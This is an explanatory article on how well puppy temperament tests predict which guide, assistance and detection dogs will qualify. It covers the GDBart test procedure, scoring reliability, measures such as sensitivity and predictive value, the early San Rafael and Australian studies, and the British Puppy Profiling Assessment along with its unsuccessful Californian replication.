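# Predicting adult working-dog outcomes from puppy temperament tests

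## How working dogs are raised and tested, and what counts as a good prediction

People train working dogs for jobs such as guiding a blind person through traffic, opening doors for someone with a physical disability, holding a suspect or finding explosives by smell. Many organisations that supply these dogs breed their own puppies, raise them for more than a year and then drop a large share of them during training, mostly because of their behaviour. Some breeders have therefore used puppy tests since the 1940s. In a puppy test, a tester leads a puppy under about three months old through a short series of standard situations while someone scores its reactions. Breeders hope that fear at eight weeks will tend to predict fear in adulthood, so that a school can act early.

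### From the litter to the harness

Guide Dogs, a British charity that breeds roughly 1,400 puppies a year, runs a typical programme. *Using the incidence and impact of behavioural conditions in guide dogs* (Caron-Lormier, Harvey and colleagues, 2016) describes its stages. A puppy born into the breeding colony goes through standard socialisation, meaning planned exposure to people, sounds and objects, and takes its puppy test at six to eight weeks. It then lives with a volunteer, called a puppy walker in Britain and a puppy raiser in the United States, until it is 12 to 14 months old. It enters kennels for basic training at about 14 months, begins advanced guiding skills at about 18 months, and starts training with the person it will guide at about 20 months.

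A dog qualifies when it finishes training and enters working service, and counts as withdrawn if the programme removes it before then. Harvey, Craigon and colleagues (2017), in *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome*, followed 1,401 Guide Dogs puppies born between December 2011 and January 2013. On average, the dogs entered training at 14.4 months and qualified at 22.0 months, while those withdrawn for behaviour left at 17.0 months. Caron-Lormier and colleagues report that about 16% of qualified dogs leave work early because of behaviour, while some 70% work until old age and retire at around ten and a half.

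Schools want early predictions because many dogs are withdrawn late. Guide Dogs aims to remove only 3% of puppies based on the puppy test. According to Harvey and colleagues, it withdrew 352 dogs for behaviour in 2013, 27% of those that had entered puppy walking. Of these withdrawals, 72%, or about 250 dogs, came during formal training, the most expensive stage, after a year of home-raising. Solomon, Shamis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models*, cite an estimate of tens of thousands of US dollars for each dog that qualifies. Withdrawal can also be hard on the dogs. Bray, Otto and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs*, point out that an unsuitable dog may leave its volunteer home for a kennel and then move again soon after, and that dogs bred for protection work are often too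 driven and reactive to make easy pets.

Some schools release dogs as early as the puppy test. Guiding Eyes for the Blind, in New York State, releases about 20% of its puppies around that time, some for medical or physical reasons, and places them as pets or with other service-dog organisations. Only about 3% leave during puppy raising and 7% at the assessment that begins formal training. These figures come from *Temporal consistency of behavior trait measurements in guide dogs* (Hilby, Rendahl and colleagues, 2025). An inaccurate puppy test would lead Guiding Eyes to reject far more good dogs than a school that removes only 3% at this stage.

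### What the work demands, and how many dogs succeed

Guide dogs need environmental soundness above all, meaning that they stay calm around traffic, noise, strange surfaces and strangers. A guide dog that swerves to avoid a metal grating may walk its owner into danger. Other assistance dogs fetch objects, alert a deaf person to sounds or respond to a medical event, usually in public places where they must ignore food and other dogs. Police and military patrol dogs search buildings and apprehend people, so they need aggression that a handler can start and stop. Detection dogs look for explosives, drugs, pests or missing people, and many police dogs do both patrol and detection work.

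The same reaction can count in a dog's favor for one job and against it for another. Bray and colleagues include chasing among the traits associated with failure in guide and service dogs. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which bred its own explosives-detection dogs from 2002 to 2012, wanted puppies that would race after a scented towel, fight to keep it and go on searching for it under a row of flower pots.

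The most often quoted success rate is 30 to 50%, which McGarrity, Sinn and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing the predictive validity of behavioral codings and behavioral ratings*, give as the share of all dogs bred that end up in the role their breeders intended. Bray and colleagues report a dropout rate of 50 to 70% for assistance dogs in professional training, and up to 80% for dogs taken from shelters. For working dogs of all kinds, Brady, Cracknell and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability and Validity of Behavioural Tests*, cite an average success rate of about half. Much of the variation between programmes comes from differences in which dogs they count and how they define success.

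| Programme | Dogs counted | Share that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide Dogs, UK | All 1,401 dogs followed | 58% qualified | Harvey and colleagues |
| Guide Dogs, UK | The 1,200 that qualified or left over behaviour | 68% qualified | Harvey and colleagues |
| Israel Guide Dog Center | 990 dogs at entry to training | 32% became guide or breeding dogs | Solomon and colleagues |
| TSA, US | 52 dogs evaluated at 12 months | 83% accepted for training | McGarrity and colleagues |
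| TSA, US | All dogs bred or bought in | 30% certified for work | McGarrity and colleagues |

The two TSA rows describe the same programme. The Israeli figure looks low partly because the centre's dogs that went on to other assistance work count as failures. Its breeding dogs count as successes, whereas Harvey and colleagues did not count breeding dogs as qualified.

A higher completion rate does not necessarily mean better dogs. *Rejections in an non-purpose bred assistance dog population* reports that 60% of assistance dogs drawn from the general dog population completed training, compared with 43% over 13 years in an American breeding programme, whose figure excludes medical cases and breeding stock. The suggested explanation is that an organisation with plenty of puppies can set a stricter standard and reject dogs sooner.

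### Inside a puppy test

GDBart, the test that Guiding Eyes gives at about eight weeks, is a convenient example because anyone can download it. *PUPPY TEST PROCEDURE* (2025), from the International Working Dog Breeding Association (IWDBA), describes the current version, and the IWDBA's *GDBART Puppy Test in a room procedure* (2018) describes an older one and includes a full equipment list. The test takes 12 to 15 minutes and needs a handler, a scorer and a helper who films and works the props. They use a pen about 24 feet square with a tunnel, a small set of stairs and several statues, which in the 2018 list include a rabbit with big eyes, an alligator and a Yoda.

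The handler puts the puppy down in the middle of the pen and leaves it alone for a minute and a half. For the next part, meeting a person, the handler walks in, crouches and waits in silence. If the puppy has not come within five seconds, the handler calls it. If it still does not come, the handler moves three steps closer, crouches and calls again, and repeats this until they meet. After giving the puppy a few treats, the handler stands still and ignores it for ten seconds while the scorer watches whether it barks for attention.

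Next the handler and puppy tour the pen. They pass 12 inches from a running fan, climb the stairs, go through the tunnel and cross unusual surfaces such as a rubber mat and a plastic grate. For the noise items, the helper runs a vacuum cleaner for five seconds with the puppy in a far corner, then runs it again while the handler walks up to the vacuum and calls the puppy. Later a metal can of rocks drops from a height of 30 inches behind the puppy, and the handler shakes the same can a foot away from the puppy. Between the noise items, the puppy wears a small harness for 30 seconds and watches an umbrella open.

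The current version combines the toy and the moving object. The handler flicks a flirt pole, a toy on the end of a line, left and right six times close to the ground, like a small animal running, and then lets the puppy catch it and tug. In 2018 the handler swept a dry mop back and forth instead. Restraint comes near the end, in a mock veterinary examination. The handler lifts the puppy's ears, lips and feet, then holds the puppy lightly as if to draw blood. The session closes with play. If a puppy shuts down, the tester must stop the whole test.

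Most of these steps come with written instructions for handling a puppy that refuses, and much of what the test measures is how the puppy responds when the handler follows them. Nearly any eight-week-old may jump when a can hits the floor, but puppies differ in whether they walk over to sniff the can on their own, come once the handler kneels behind it, or stay away however often the handler calls.

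### From reactions to scores

The scorer records all this on the Behavior Checklist, a 52-item form that many guide and assistance dog schools share. Most items are scored from 5 (problem absent) to 1 (severe), with very mild, mild and moderate in between. IWDBA's *Behavior Checklist Definitions* (2024) defines each level by how much the dog loses its composure and how fast it recovers. On noise sensitivity, a puppy with a very mild reaction returns to normal almost at once. A mild reaction involves a brief loss of attention and improves with repetition. A dog with a moderate reaction needs considerable support and up to a minute to get used to the sound. A dog with a severe reaction needs longer than that or never settles.

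Two practice sheets from Guiding Eyes give examples of scored puppy tests. IWDBA's *Henna BCLPractice* (2024) covers a female Labrador tested at 55 days old. Henna whined at the fence when alone in the pen. She later chewed the umbrella, grabbed the flirt pole and readily gave it up for food. Her scores were mild for noise and for fear of objects, and she showed no fear of strangers or heights. IWDBA's *Joy BCLPractice* (2024) covers another female Labrador, tested at 54 days old, who had the same mild score for noise but a moderate one for fear of objects. The same person scored both puppies. Each sheet also gives an overall mark from 1 to 9. Henna received a 6 and Joy a 3, which is the highest mark in the band for dogs that are unlikely to be usable. The mark compares a dog only with others in the same programme at the same time, so a 6 at one school may not equal a 6 at another.

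The test is also only part of the first checklist. In *GD Bart Puppy Test*, West, the Guiding Eyes behaviour specialist who scored both puppies, advises adding three to six observations from early socialisation sessions. West lists several uses for the results besides forecasting, such as matching a puppy with a suitable volunteer and seeing what sort of offspring a breeding pair produces, and a test could serve those purposes well even if it forecast badly.

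Any of these uses depends on inter-rater reliability, which is how closely two people scoring the same dog agree. The raw percentage of agreement flatters the scorers when most dogs get the same mark, so researchers often use a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two scorers each pass 90 of 100 puppies at random, they will still agree on about 82 (81 that both pass and one that both fail). If they actually agree on 91, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The raw figure of 91% therefore makes the scorers look more consistent than they are.

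There is little evidence on how well observers agree when they score these tests. Brady and colleagues reviewed 16 papers on behavioural tests for working dogs and found figures for agreement between observers in only four. Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of a Behavior Test for Predicting Puppies' Suitability as Detection Dogs*, measured agreement and found it high. The people who maintain the Behavior Checklist have also tried to improve agreement. In 2022 they rewrote the definition of aggression towards strangers because scorers were not separating it well from fear of strangers, and IAABC's *The Behavior Checklist (BCL)* advertises a scorers' exam whose certificate lapses after 24 months. Even perfect agreement about a puppy's reaction, however, does not show that the reaction will last as the puppy grows.

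### Judging a forecast

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome. In an invented example, a school breeds 100 puppies and tests them all at eight weeks. The test marks 20 as likely failures, but the school ignores the result and raises and trains every dog. In the end, 65 qualify and 35 do not.

| | Later withdrawn | Later qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as likely failures | 10 | 10 | 20 |
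| Not marked | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Several measures come out of these four numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all dogs that qualify, whatever their scores | 65/100 = 65% |
| Accuracy | Share of all forecasts that prove right | (10 + 55)/100 = 65% |
| Sensitivity | Of the dogs later withdrawn, the share the test had marked | 10/35 = 29% |
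| Specificity | Of the dogs that qualified, the share the test had left unmarked | 55/65 = 85% |
| Positive predictive value | Of the dogs the test marked, the share later withdrawn | 10/20 = 50% |

If 65 of 100 puppies go on to qualify, predicting that all of them will, without testing any, is right 65% of the time. An accuracy of 65% is therefore no reason to buy the test.

The test in the example does slightly better than chance. Ten of the 20 puppies it marked would fail, compared with about seven of 20 picked at random. But a school that removed the marked puppies would also lose ten future guide dogs. To still end up with 65 guide dogs, it would have to breed about 118 puppies instead of 100, and it would train about 95 of them, five or six fewer than without the test. That might save money if training costs vastly more than breeding, but the benefit is much smaller than most readers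 would expect from a test described as "65% accurate".

The base rate also changes what a mark means. If *w* is the share of dogs that a programme withdraws, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *w*) / (sensitivity × *w* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *w*))

In a programme that withdraws 65% of its dogs, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct for 78% of the puppies it marked, up from 50%. In a programme that withdraws 10%, it would be correct for 17%. A school therefore cannot assume that a test will have the same predictive value it had at another school.

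Accuracy can also be misleading in real studies. Solomon and colleagues trained a statistical model on Behavior Checklist scores that the Israeli dogs received on entering formal training, well past puppyhood. The model was 68.45% accurate, but predicting that every dog would be unsuccessful would have been 68.3% accurate, since 676 of the 990 dogs were. The model had predictive value that its accuracy didn't show, because it ranked a randomly chosen successful dog above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the trainers' written comments raised accuracy to 76%.

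West's presentation reports a "prediction of success" that is harder to interpret. It rises from 34.4% for checklists completed at two months to 85.1% at the final test before placement, in which a blindfolded trainer works the dog. The presentation doesn't give a formula or a base rate. The 34.4% is probably not accuracy in the ordinary sense, because predicting the more common of two outcomes for every dog would be right at least half the time. The upward trend with age is believable, but a school can't use the 34.4% to decide what to do with a puppy.

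Hilby and colleagues used data from 3,969 Labradors at Guiding Eyes to test whether early checklist scores predicted later ones, counting a good score as the positive result. When they averaged related items into broad traits, more than 90% of dogs with a good early score also had a good later one. But kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was generally close to zero between the puppy test and later assessments. This happened because nearly all the dogs still in the programme scored well, so those with a good score at eight weeks were little more likely than the others to score well later.

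One problem with those data is that the test had already helped decide which dogs stayed. Guiding Eyes released 15 to 30% of each year's puppies early, and released puppies have no later scores, so nobody can learn how many of them would have turned out well. In the invented table, the top row would be missing. Harvey and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of older dogs by withholding their questionnaire results from Guide Dogs until every dog had finished training. Researchers can learn more about a test from a small cohort handled this way than from thousands of dogs whose scores influenced whether they stayed.

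## The first guide-dog puppy tests, in California and Australia

A shortage of good adult dogs led to the first puppy test for guide dogs. Guide Dogs for the Blind, a school in San Rafael, California (separate from the British charity Guide Dogs), started in 1942 with adult dogs from kennels in Europe and the United States. Clarence Pfaffenberger, its volunteer director of research, found that trainers could seldom bring more than two in ten of them up to standard, even after careful screening. In the late 1940s he took the problem to Bar Harbor, Maine, where John Paul Scott, John Fuller and their colleagues were studying how dogs develop. They helped him build a test that the school could give before paying for formal training.

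### Weekly tests at San Rafael

Scott believed that puppies pass through critical periods, short stretches when experience has lasting effects, and that a puppy's brain has its adult form by seven weeks. If he was right, someone testing a puppy at eight weeks was already seeing something close to the adult dog.

Sports Illustrated's *A New Lead to Superdogs* (1960) describes the routine that Pfaffenberger built on these ideas. The puppies met only a few kennel workers until their seventh week. From eight weeks, each puppy had a weekly half-hour session in which a handler walked it on a leash, taught it to sit, heel and come, and rolled a rubber ball for it to fetch. Pfaffenberger valued fetching highly and took it as a sign of willingness to please. The handler then introduced the puppy to unfamiliar people, noises and animals such as cats. Two observers scored the puppy from 0 to 5 on how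 quickly it learned, how playful or shy it was and how well it coped with each new situation.

The puppies took their final exam at the end of the 12th week. A board of eight watched each puppy walk along a mock city block, past a fire hydrant, strolling people and a tricycle left in its way. Then someone pushed a hand cart straight at the puppy. After the cart had passed and stopped, the handler led the puppy back to it. One German shepherd earned top marks by getting out of the cart's way quickly without showing fear. The board then decided whether the school would keep the puppy for training.

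The cart and the tricycle resemble the vacuum cleaner and the statues in GDBart, Guiding Eyes' current test. But GDBart is a single short session. The San Rafael sessions went on for weeks and also taught the puppies, so a puppy that went through all of them had learned to walk on a leash among strangers, whatever its score.

### What raised the success rate

After two years of comparing scores with later results, Pfaffenberger concluded that he could predict with reasonable accuracy which 12-week-old puppies could become guide dogs. By 1960, according to Sports Illustrated, 90% of the puppies bred at the school were becoming guide dogs, up from 20 to 25% at the start. The Institute of Canine Biology, which teaches genetics to dog breeders, puts the starting figure at 9% for dogs donated by the public and cites Pfaffenberger's 1963 book for the later 90%. Slabbert and Odendaal (1999), in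 *Early prediction of adult police dog efficiency*, still cited the book as evidence of a high correlation between doing well early and becoming a guide dog.

The 90% figure is hard to accept as stated, because the magazine applies it to all puppies bred at the school but also reports that in the early years many failed the test or scored too low to be kept. As with the TSA's figures, the rate depends on which dogs the school counted. If it rejected 40 of every 100 puppies at 12 weeks, qualifying 90% of the rest would mean qualifying 54% of all it bred. The Los Angeles Times' 1985 report *Guide Dog Training Center* gives a pass rate of about 50% for the same school. Either the two figures cover different dogs, or the school had become much stricter or much less successful by then.

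Some improvement over the donated adults is plausible, but the school changed several things at once. When many puppies scored badly, Pfaffenberger and Scott blamed the dogs rather than the test, and the school began breeding from the highest scorers, often mating close relatives. By 1960 one German shepherd, Frankie of Ledge Acres, accounted for half the ancestry of most shepherd litters there. Pfaffenberger also found that good puppies could become untrainable if they stayed in a kennel past 12 or 13 weeks, so the school began moving them into family homes by that age. Better parents and better rearing could each have produced more guide dogs even if nobody had looked at the test scores.

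Rearing can also make a test look more predictive than it is. IWDBA's *Critical periods of socialization and impact on temperament of the dog* (2023), a set of slides for guide-dog breeders, compares puppies that had different amounts of early socialisation. The groups differed in the number of low scores on both the puppy test (p = 0.04) and their last checklist (p = 0.02). If a school improves its socialisation over ten years, test scores and success will rise together. The two would be correlated over that period even if the test could not distinguish between puppies raised in the same way.

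Australian records give a rough idea of how much breeding and rearing can affect a dog's suitability for guide work. The Royal Guide Dogs for the Blind Association of Australia bred some puppies and accepted others from the public, and placed both with volunteers at 6 to 12 weeks old. It also took in donated adults, which went straight to the trainers. Goddard and Beilharz (1983), in *Genetics of traits which determine the suitability of dogs as guide-dogs*, compared how the three groups fared after trainers had assessed them.

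| Dogs | Bred by the Association | Raised by its volunteers | Share that qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association's own puppies | Yes | Yes | 47% |
| Donated puppies | No | Yes | 33% |
| Donated adults | No | No | 19% |

They attributed the difference between the two groups of puppies mainly to genes, and the difference between donated puppies and donated adults mainly to rearing. The Association chose its breeding stock chiefly for lack of fear and kept the parents whose offspring turned out well. Success more than doubled from the bottom row to the top row, and their explanation for the increase does not include a puppy test.

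The rearing effect is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the worst performers among the volunteers' puppies had already been removed before the trainers saw them. Goddard and Beilharz (1982), in *Genetic and Environmental Factors Affecting the Suitability of Dogs as Guide Dogs*, counted from the day puppies went to volunteers and found success rates of 38% for the Association's own puppies and 19% for donated ones. The puppies can't be fairly compared with dogs donated as adults, because the Association had also turned away many of those. Home-bred puppies did better than donated puppies under either way of counting.

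### Breeding for a test score

In 1976 Scott and Bielfelt published an analysis of the San Rafael testing programme. According to the Institute of Canine Biology, more than ten years of records from the school showed that choosing breeding stock by puppy test results improved the puppies' scores but did not change the share of dogs that finished the programme.

This result is relevant to anyone who selects on a test, but the evidence for it is less clear than that summary suggests. Goddard and Beilharz discuss a graph from the same analysis that compares the success rates of the school's own dogs and donated adults. The home-bred dogs' lead grew from 1950 on. Goddard and Beilharz took this as a sign of genetic improvement, but warned that better puppy rearing could also have caused it. They also noticed that the two groups had good and bad years together. Donated adults had never taken the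 puppy test or lived with the school's volunteers, so something else must have affected both groups, perhaps a change of trainers or in the demand for dogs. The two accounts could both be true if success did rise but selection on the test contributed nothing to it, though Goddard and Beilharz don't establish this.

The result is at least what one would expect if the puppy test was a poor proxy, meaning a stand-in that is easy to measure but only loosely tied to the thing a breeder wants. Geneticists have a standard way to calculate what happens when breeders select on one trait and hope to improve another:

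gain in test score = *i* × *h*²(test)

gain in working ability = *i* × *h*(test) × *h*(work) × *r*

Both gains are measured in standard deviations per generation. Here *i* is how far above average the chosen parents scored, *h*² is heritability (the share of the differences among dogs that comes from their genes), and *r* is the genetic correlation (the extent to which genes that raise the test score also raise working ability).

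Suppose the parents scored one standard deviation above average, both heritabilities are 0.4, and *r* is only 0.1. Each generation then gains 0.4 standard deviations on the test and 0.04 in working ability. If nothing else changes, after five generations the average puppy outscores about 98% of the puppies the school started with, so the programme appears to be working. But working ability has risen by only 0.2 standard deviations, enough to raise a 50% success rate to about 58%. A school could easily miss that gain, because success rates can vary by much more. Among the Australian Association's own dogs, the rate was 50% in 1968 and 19% in 1972.

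Some evidence suggests that *r* was low at San Rafael. Scott and Bielfelt found that the school rejected dogs mainly for fearfulness, distraction and aggression, and concluded that dogs failed because emotional reactions interfered, not because they lacked intelligence. Yet the weekly scores that Pfaffenberger's observers gave included how fast a puppy learned and how it fetched. The school's trainers made a similar mistake with older dogs. Goddard and Beilharz point out that the trainers' scores did not cover fear, distraction or aggression, and so had little to do with which dogs the school rejected.

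Willingness, which fetching was supposed to reveal, is also hard to score. Six Australian trainers rated the same nine dogs on a walk. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.70 for nervousness and zero for willingness. One walk may have been too short to judge willingness, since the trainers normally had about three weeks.

Another weakness is that puppies were still living with their littermates when they took the test. Across 13 tests at 7 to 12 weeks, Scott and Bielfelt found that 14% of the variation lay between litters of the same two parents. Such litters differ by chance in their genes, but also in circumstances such as litter size and the mother's condition, so a breeder who picks puppies from a high-scoring litter is partly picking those circumstances. In Australia, Goddard and Beilharz found no significant litter effect on whether dogs eventually succeeded, and suggested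 that the litter's influence fades once the puppies go to separate homes. They also cautioned that Scott and Bielfelt's analysis did not remove differences between years, which may account for some of the 14%.

### What lasted from puppyhood in the Australian dogs

Goddard and Beilharz first examined why dogs failed. In the records of 1,031 dogs born between 1963 and 1975, fearfulness was by far the most common reason, leading to the rejection of 27% of the Association's own dogs and 44% of donated puppies. No other kind of behaviour reached 10% in either group. A puppy test that predicted only fearfulness would therefore have been useful.

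They next asked whether fearfulness is one trait or many. If a dog's fear of lorries were unrelated to its fear of strangers, a test would need a separate item for everything the dog could meet at work. Goddard and Beilharz (1984), in *A factor analysis of fearfulness in potential guide dogs*, recorded approach, avoidance, posture and tail position in response to many stimuli. The measurements were generally correlated, and dogs that shrank from one thing tended to shrink from others. In *A multivariate analysis of the genetics of fearfulness in potential guide dogs* (Goddard and Beilharz, 1985), they crossed Labradors, German shepherds, boxers and kelpies and took 38 measures of fear. Litters differed in general fearfulness for genetic reasons, with no sign that a litter's shared surroundings mattered.

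Both findings made fear promising to test for early. A tester can measure a general trait by adding up reactions to several objects and people, so that one odd reaction counts for less. A trait with a genetic basis may also be more likely to persist after a puppy changes homes.

*Early prediction of adult behaviour in potential guide dogs* (Goddard and Beilharz, 1986) tested this directly, by giving dogs a battery of tests between four weeks and six months of age and then measuring their fearfulness, activity and learning ability as adults. Consistent differences in fearfulness appeared at about eight weeks. Predictions of adult fear improved as the dogs got older, and the most useful tests exposed them to an unfamiliar person, dog or place, or to certain unusual objects. These results gave some support to Pfaffenberger's use of a cart and mock street, though eight weeks was close to the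 earliest age at which such a test could provide any information about fear.

Puppies differed consistently in activity from four weeks, earlier than they did in fear, but Goddard and Beilharz found that a puppy's activity correlated poorly with its activity as an adult. This is probably because frightened puppies kept still, so a low activity score could come from either a placid puppy or a scared one. In the adult dogs of the 1983 study, however, anxiety and excitability tended to occur together, which Goddard and Beilharz interpreted as an active response to fear. A puppy that freezes when scared might therefore become a restless adult, with a much higher activity score but about the same level of fear.

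None of the tests predicted how well the adults did on specific learning tasks. This casts some doubt on the San Rafael sessions, where observers scored how fast puppies learned. The 1983 study had found something similar in much older dogs. Trainers' scores from early in training were somewhat related to how 87 finished dogs coped with stressful situations and strange places, but not to skills such as leaving enough room for a person on the dog's right.

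Goddard and Beilharz concluded that a school wanting to breed less fearful dogs would choose parents more accurately among adults than among puppies, though they did not say that early fear scores were worthless. A school that must decide early can expect better predictions at six months, the oldest age they tested, than at eight weeks, but it has to weigh that against the cost of four more months of rearing.

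Forecasting was difficult even at 12 to 18 months, when most of the Association's dogs came in for training. The trainers' scores accounted for 21% of the variation in whether dogs succeeded, but the trainers gave those scores while deciding which dogs to reject. Among the dogs they accepted, the scores accounted for under 4% of the variation in which ones finished. Part of that drop was inevitable, because the trainers had already rejected the most fearful dogs and the remaining dogs were more alike.

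## One puppy test tried at two guide-dog schools

The British charity Guide Dogs developed the Puppy Profiling Assessment (PPA), and researchers followed several hundred of the tested puppies to find out which ones qualified. The test identified a handful that were very likely to fail. Guide Dogs for the Blind, the Californian school where Pfaffenberger had worked, later tried the PPA on its own puppies, but the results did not predict how they would turn out.

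### Eight subtests, eleven scores

*Crossbreed genetic analysis of a standardised behavioural test* (Evans, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) describes the puppies' first weeks. Most litters are born in volunteers' homes. At six weeks all the puppies come to the charity's breeding centre for veterinary checks, vaccinations, intensive socialisation and the PPA, and at seven weeks they leave for a puppy walker's home. Most puppies therefore take the test within days of arriving in an unfamiliar building.

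*Application of Survival Analysis and Multistate Modeling to Understand Animal Behavior* (Asher, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) lists eight subtests. Staff score each reaction from 1 to 7 against written descriptions. Five subtests produce one score each. The other three each produce two, one for the puppy's reaction to the toy, the stroking or the moving object, and one for how it then responds to the person. According to *Genetic evaluation of traits in a standardized behavioral test* (Tootill, Evans and colleagues, 2015), each score measures either responsiveness to the assessor or confidence with things in the surroundings.

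| Subtest | What happens | Heritability of the score or scores |
|---|---|---|
| Following | The assessor encourages the puppy to follow | 0.24 |
| Retrieve | The assessor encourages it to fetch a toy | 0.21 (toy), 0.21 (person) |
| Restraint | The assessor holds it briefly and gently | 0.14 |
| Noise | A recording of aircraft plays | 0.01 |
| Stroking | The assessor strokes it | 0.24 (stroking), 0.19 (person) |
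| Squirrel | A small furry object on a string moves fast, like prey | 0.13 (object), 0.09 (person) |
| Tunnel | The assessor encourages it to go through | 0.16 |
| Ramp | The assessor encourages it to walk over | 0.13 |

The heritabilities come from Evans and colleagues, who analysed 2,127 puppies from 298 litters. They could not distinguish the figures for restraint and noise from zero. Genes accounted for about 1% of the differences in noise scores and the test batch for about 11%, so the noise score may have reflected conditions on the day more than any lasting trait. This is a drawback because guide dogs work beside traffic. Most of the other scores seem to capture real differences between puppies, because relatives scored alike, but a puppy can still outgrow an inherited reaction that it shows at six weeks.

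### Fourteen failures out of fifteen

In the first follow-up, *A standardized behavior test for potential guide dog puppies* (2013), Asher, Blythe and colleagues found that combining three subtests (stroking, squirrel and ramp) helped predict whether a dog would finish training. Riemer, Müller and colleagues summarise the results in *The Predictive Value of Early Behavioural Assessments in Pet Dogs* (2014). Of the 465 puppies that took the test and went on to training, 64% qualified. The rate was 66% among the 450 that scored above a proposed cut-off, and 14 of the 15 that scored below it failed.

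These percentages are enough to rebuild the full table, give or take a couple of dogs.

| | Failed | Qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the cut-off | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Above the cut-off | 153 | 297 | 450 |
| Total | 167 | 298 | 465 |

Of the 15 puppies that scored below the cut-off, 14 later failed, a positive predictive value of about 93%. Only one of the 298 dogs that qualified had scored that low, so specificity was about 99.7%. But the test identified only 14 of the 167 dogs that failed, a sensitivity of about 8%. Overall accuracy was 67%, compared with 64% for predicting that every puppy would qualify.

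Harvey and colleagues give the test's positive predictive value as 8%, but they use that term for what most researchers call sensitivity, so their figure agrees with the table.

The 8% may slightly understate the test's performance. Riemer and colleagues do not separate dogs that failed because of behaviour from dogs that failed because of health, and a behaviour test could not be expected to catch the health failures. In Harvey and colleagues' later cohort from the same school, roughly a fifth of withdrawals involved health. If that was also true of these dogs, the test caught about 11% of the behavioural failures.

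Guide Dogs used the PPA with the aim of removing only 3% of puppies, which suits a test like this. A similar share fell below the cut-off in the 2013 study (15 of 465, or 3.2%). If the same rates held in a year with 1,400 puppies, the school would remove about 42, of which 39 would have failed and three would have become guide dogs. It would save the cost of raising those 39 and spare them a change of home a year or more later. About 460 other puppies would still fail, and the success rate among the dogs it kept would rise by only two percentage points. The test is worth having if it is cheap, but it would prevent very few late withdrawals.

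### Whether the cut-off was chosen after the fact

The 93% would be more convincing if the researchers had fixed the cut-off before they knew how the dogs turned out, but they probably chose it using the same 465 dogs. Riemer and colleagues call the cut-off "proposed" and point out that researchers in this field usually decide which subtests are predictive after seeing the results. Neither they nor Asher and colleagues mention anyone checking the cut-off on a new group of puppies.

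Choosing the cut-off and subtests after the outcomes are known makes a test look better than it is. Suppose a researcher ranks all 465 puppies by score and already knows which ones failed. The researcher can place the cut-off just below the lowest-scoring successful dog, but it will not separate next year's puppies as well. The researcher can also choose from 56 possible combinations of three subtests out of eight.

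Still, luck alone is unlikely to have produced the whole result. If someone had picked 15 of these puppies at random, the chance of 14 or more failing would have been less than one in 100,000. Even a researcher who tried a thousand combinations of subtests and cut-offs would have had less than a 1% chance of finding one that good in meaningless data. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence against luck, because it treats the puppies as independent, and littermates may share both a low score and a poor outcome. With only 15 puppies below the line, the true failure rate for such puppies could also be anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%, even before allowing for the choice of cut-off. A low score would probably predict failure correctly less than 93% of the time, but still much more often than the 36% a school would get by picking puppies at random.

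In a 2017 paper, Asher and colleagues analysed PPA scores from 801 British puppies, 289 of which the school withdrew from training. They used survival analysis, which takes account of when each dog left as well as whether it left. Only one of the 11 scores, how well the puppy responded to the person after seeing the squirrel, was associated with the risk of withdrawal for behaviour. Each extra point was associated with a 19% lower rate of withdrawal (p = 0.0047). With 11 scores, chance would produce at least one result that strong about one time in 20. Stroking and the ramp, the other two parts of the 2013 combination, showed no such association.

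Among the dogs that the school withdrew during training, those that had been keener to retrieve a toy as puppies left about five weeks sooner, which Pfaffenberger would not have expected.

It is unclear whether the 801 puppies are an independent check. The paper describes their data as already published in one place and as separate from the 2013 data in another. It also gives their birth years as 2006 and 2007 but the test year as 2012. Some or all of the 465 dogs may therefore be among the 801. If so, even the squirrel result partly counts the same evidence twice.

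### The attempt to repeat it in California

Guide Dogs for the Blind published its own trial of the PPA, *Evaluating the generalizability of a standardized behavior test in predicting programmatic success*, in *Applied Animal Behaviour Science* in May 2024. According to its summary, *Does a Standardized Test of Puppy Behavior Predict Guide Dog Success?*, the school analysed data from 249 puppies, and none of the eight subtests predicted whether a puppy would become a guide dog or a breeding dog. The school suggests that a test's predictive value may vary with training methods and environment, and recommends that programmes keep evaluating such tests for themselves.

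A study of 249 puppies is large enough to detect a very useful subtest. If 75% of the puppies in the better-scoring half on a subtest had succeeded, compared with 55% in the other half, a study this size would have detected the difference about nine times in ten. It could easily have missed a smaller difference. If the squirrel score predicted success as well in California as it seemed to among the 801 British puppies, the study had only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

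The study was also poorly suited to testing the main British claim, which concerned the lowest 3% of puppies. In a group of 249, that is about eight dogs. Even if nearly all of them failed, they would barely affect an analysis that looked for a trend across all the puppies on one subtest at a time. Checking the claim requires applying the British cut-off to the combined score and counting how many dogs below it failed, but the school's summary reports results only for the subtests.

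### Why the results might differ

The school's own explanation, that rearing and training differ between programmes, is plausible. IWDBA (2023), in slides from a workshop for breeders, reports that puppies usually gain confidence up to about 16 weeks if people socialise them well, so whether a timid puppy recovers might depend on the skill of the volunteer who raises it. Hilby and colleagues found that dogs with poor early scores at Guiding Eyes either improved with help or left the programme. If Californian volunteers and trainers were better at helping such puppies, a low score would predict adult outcomes less well there. But nobody has shown that they were better, and differences between programmes could explain almost any failure to repeat a finding.

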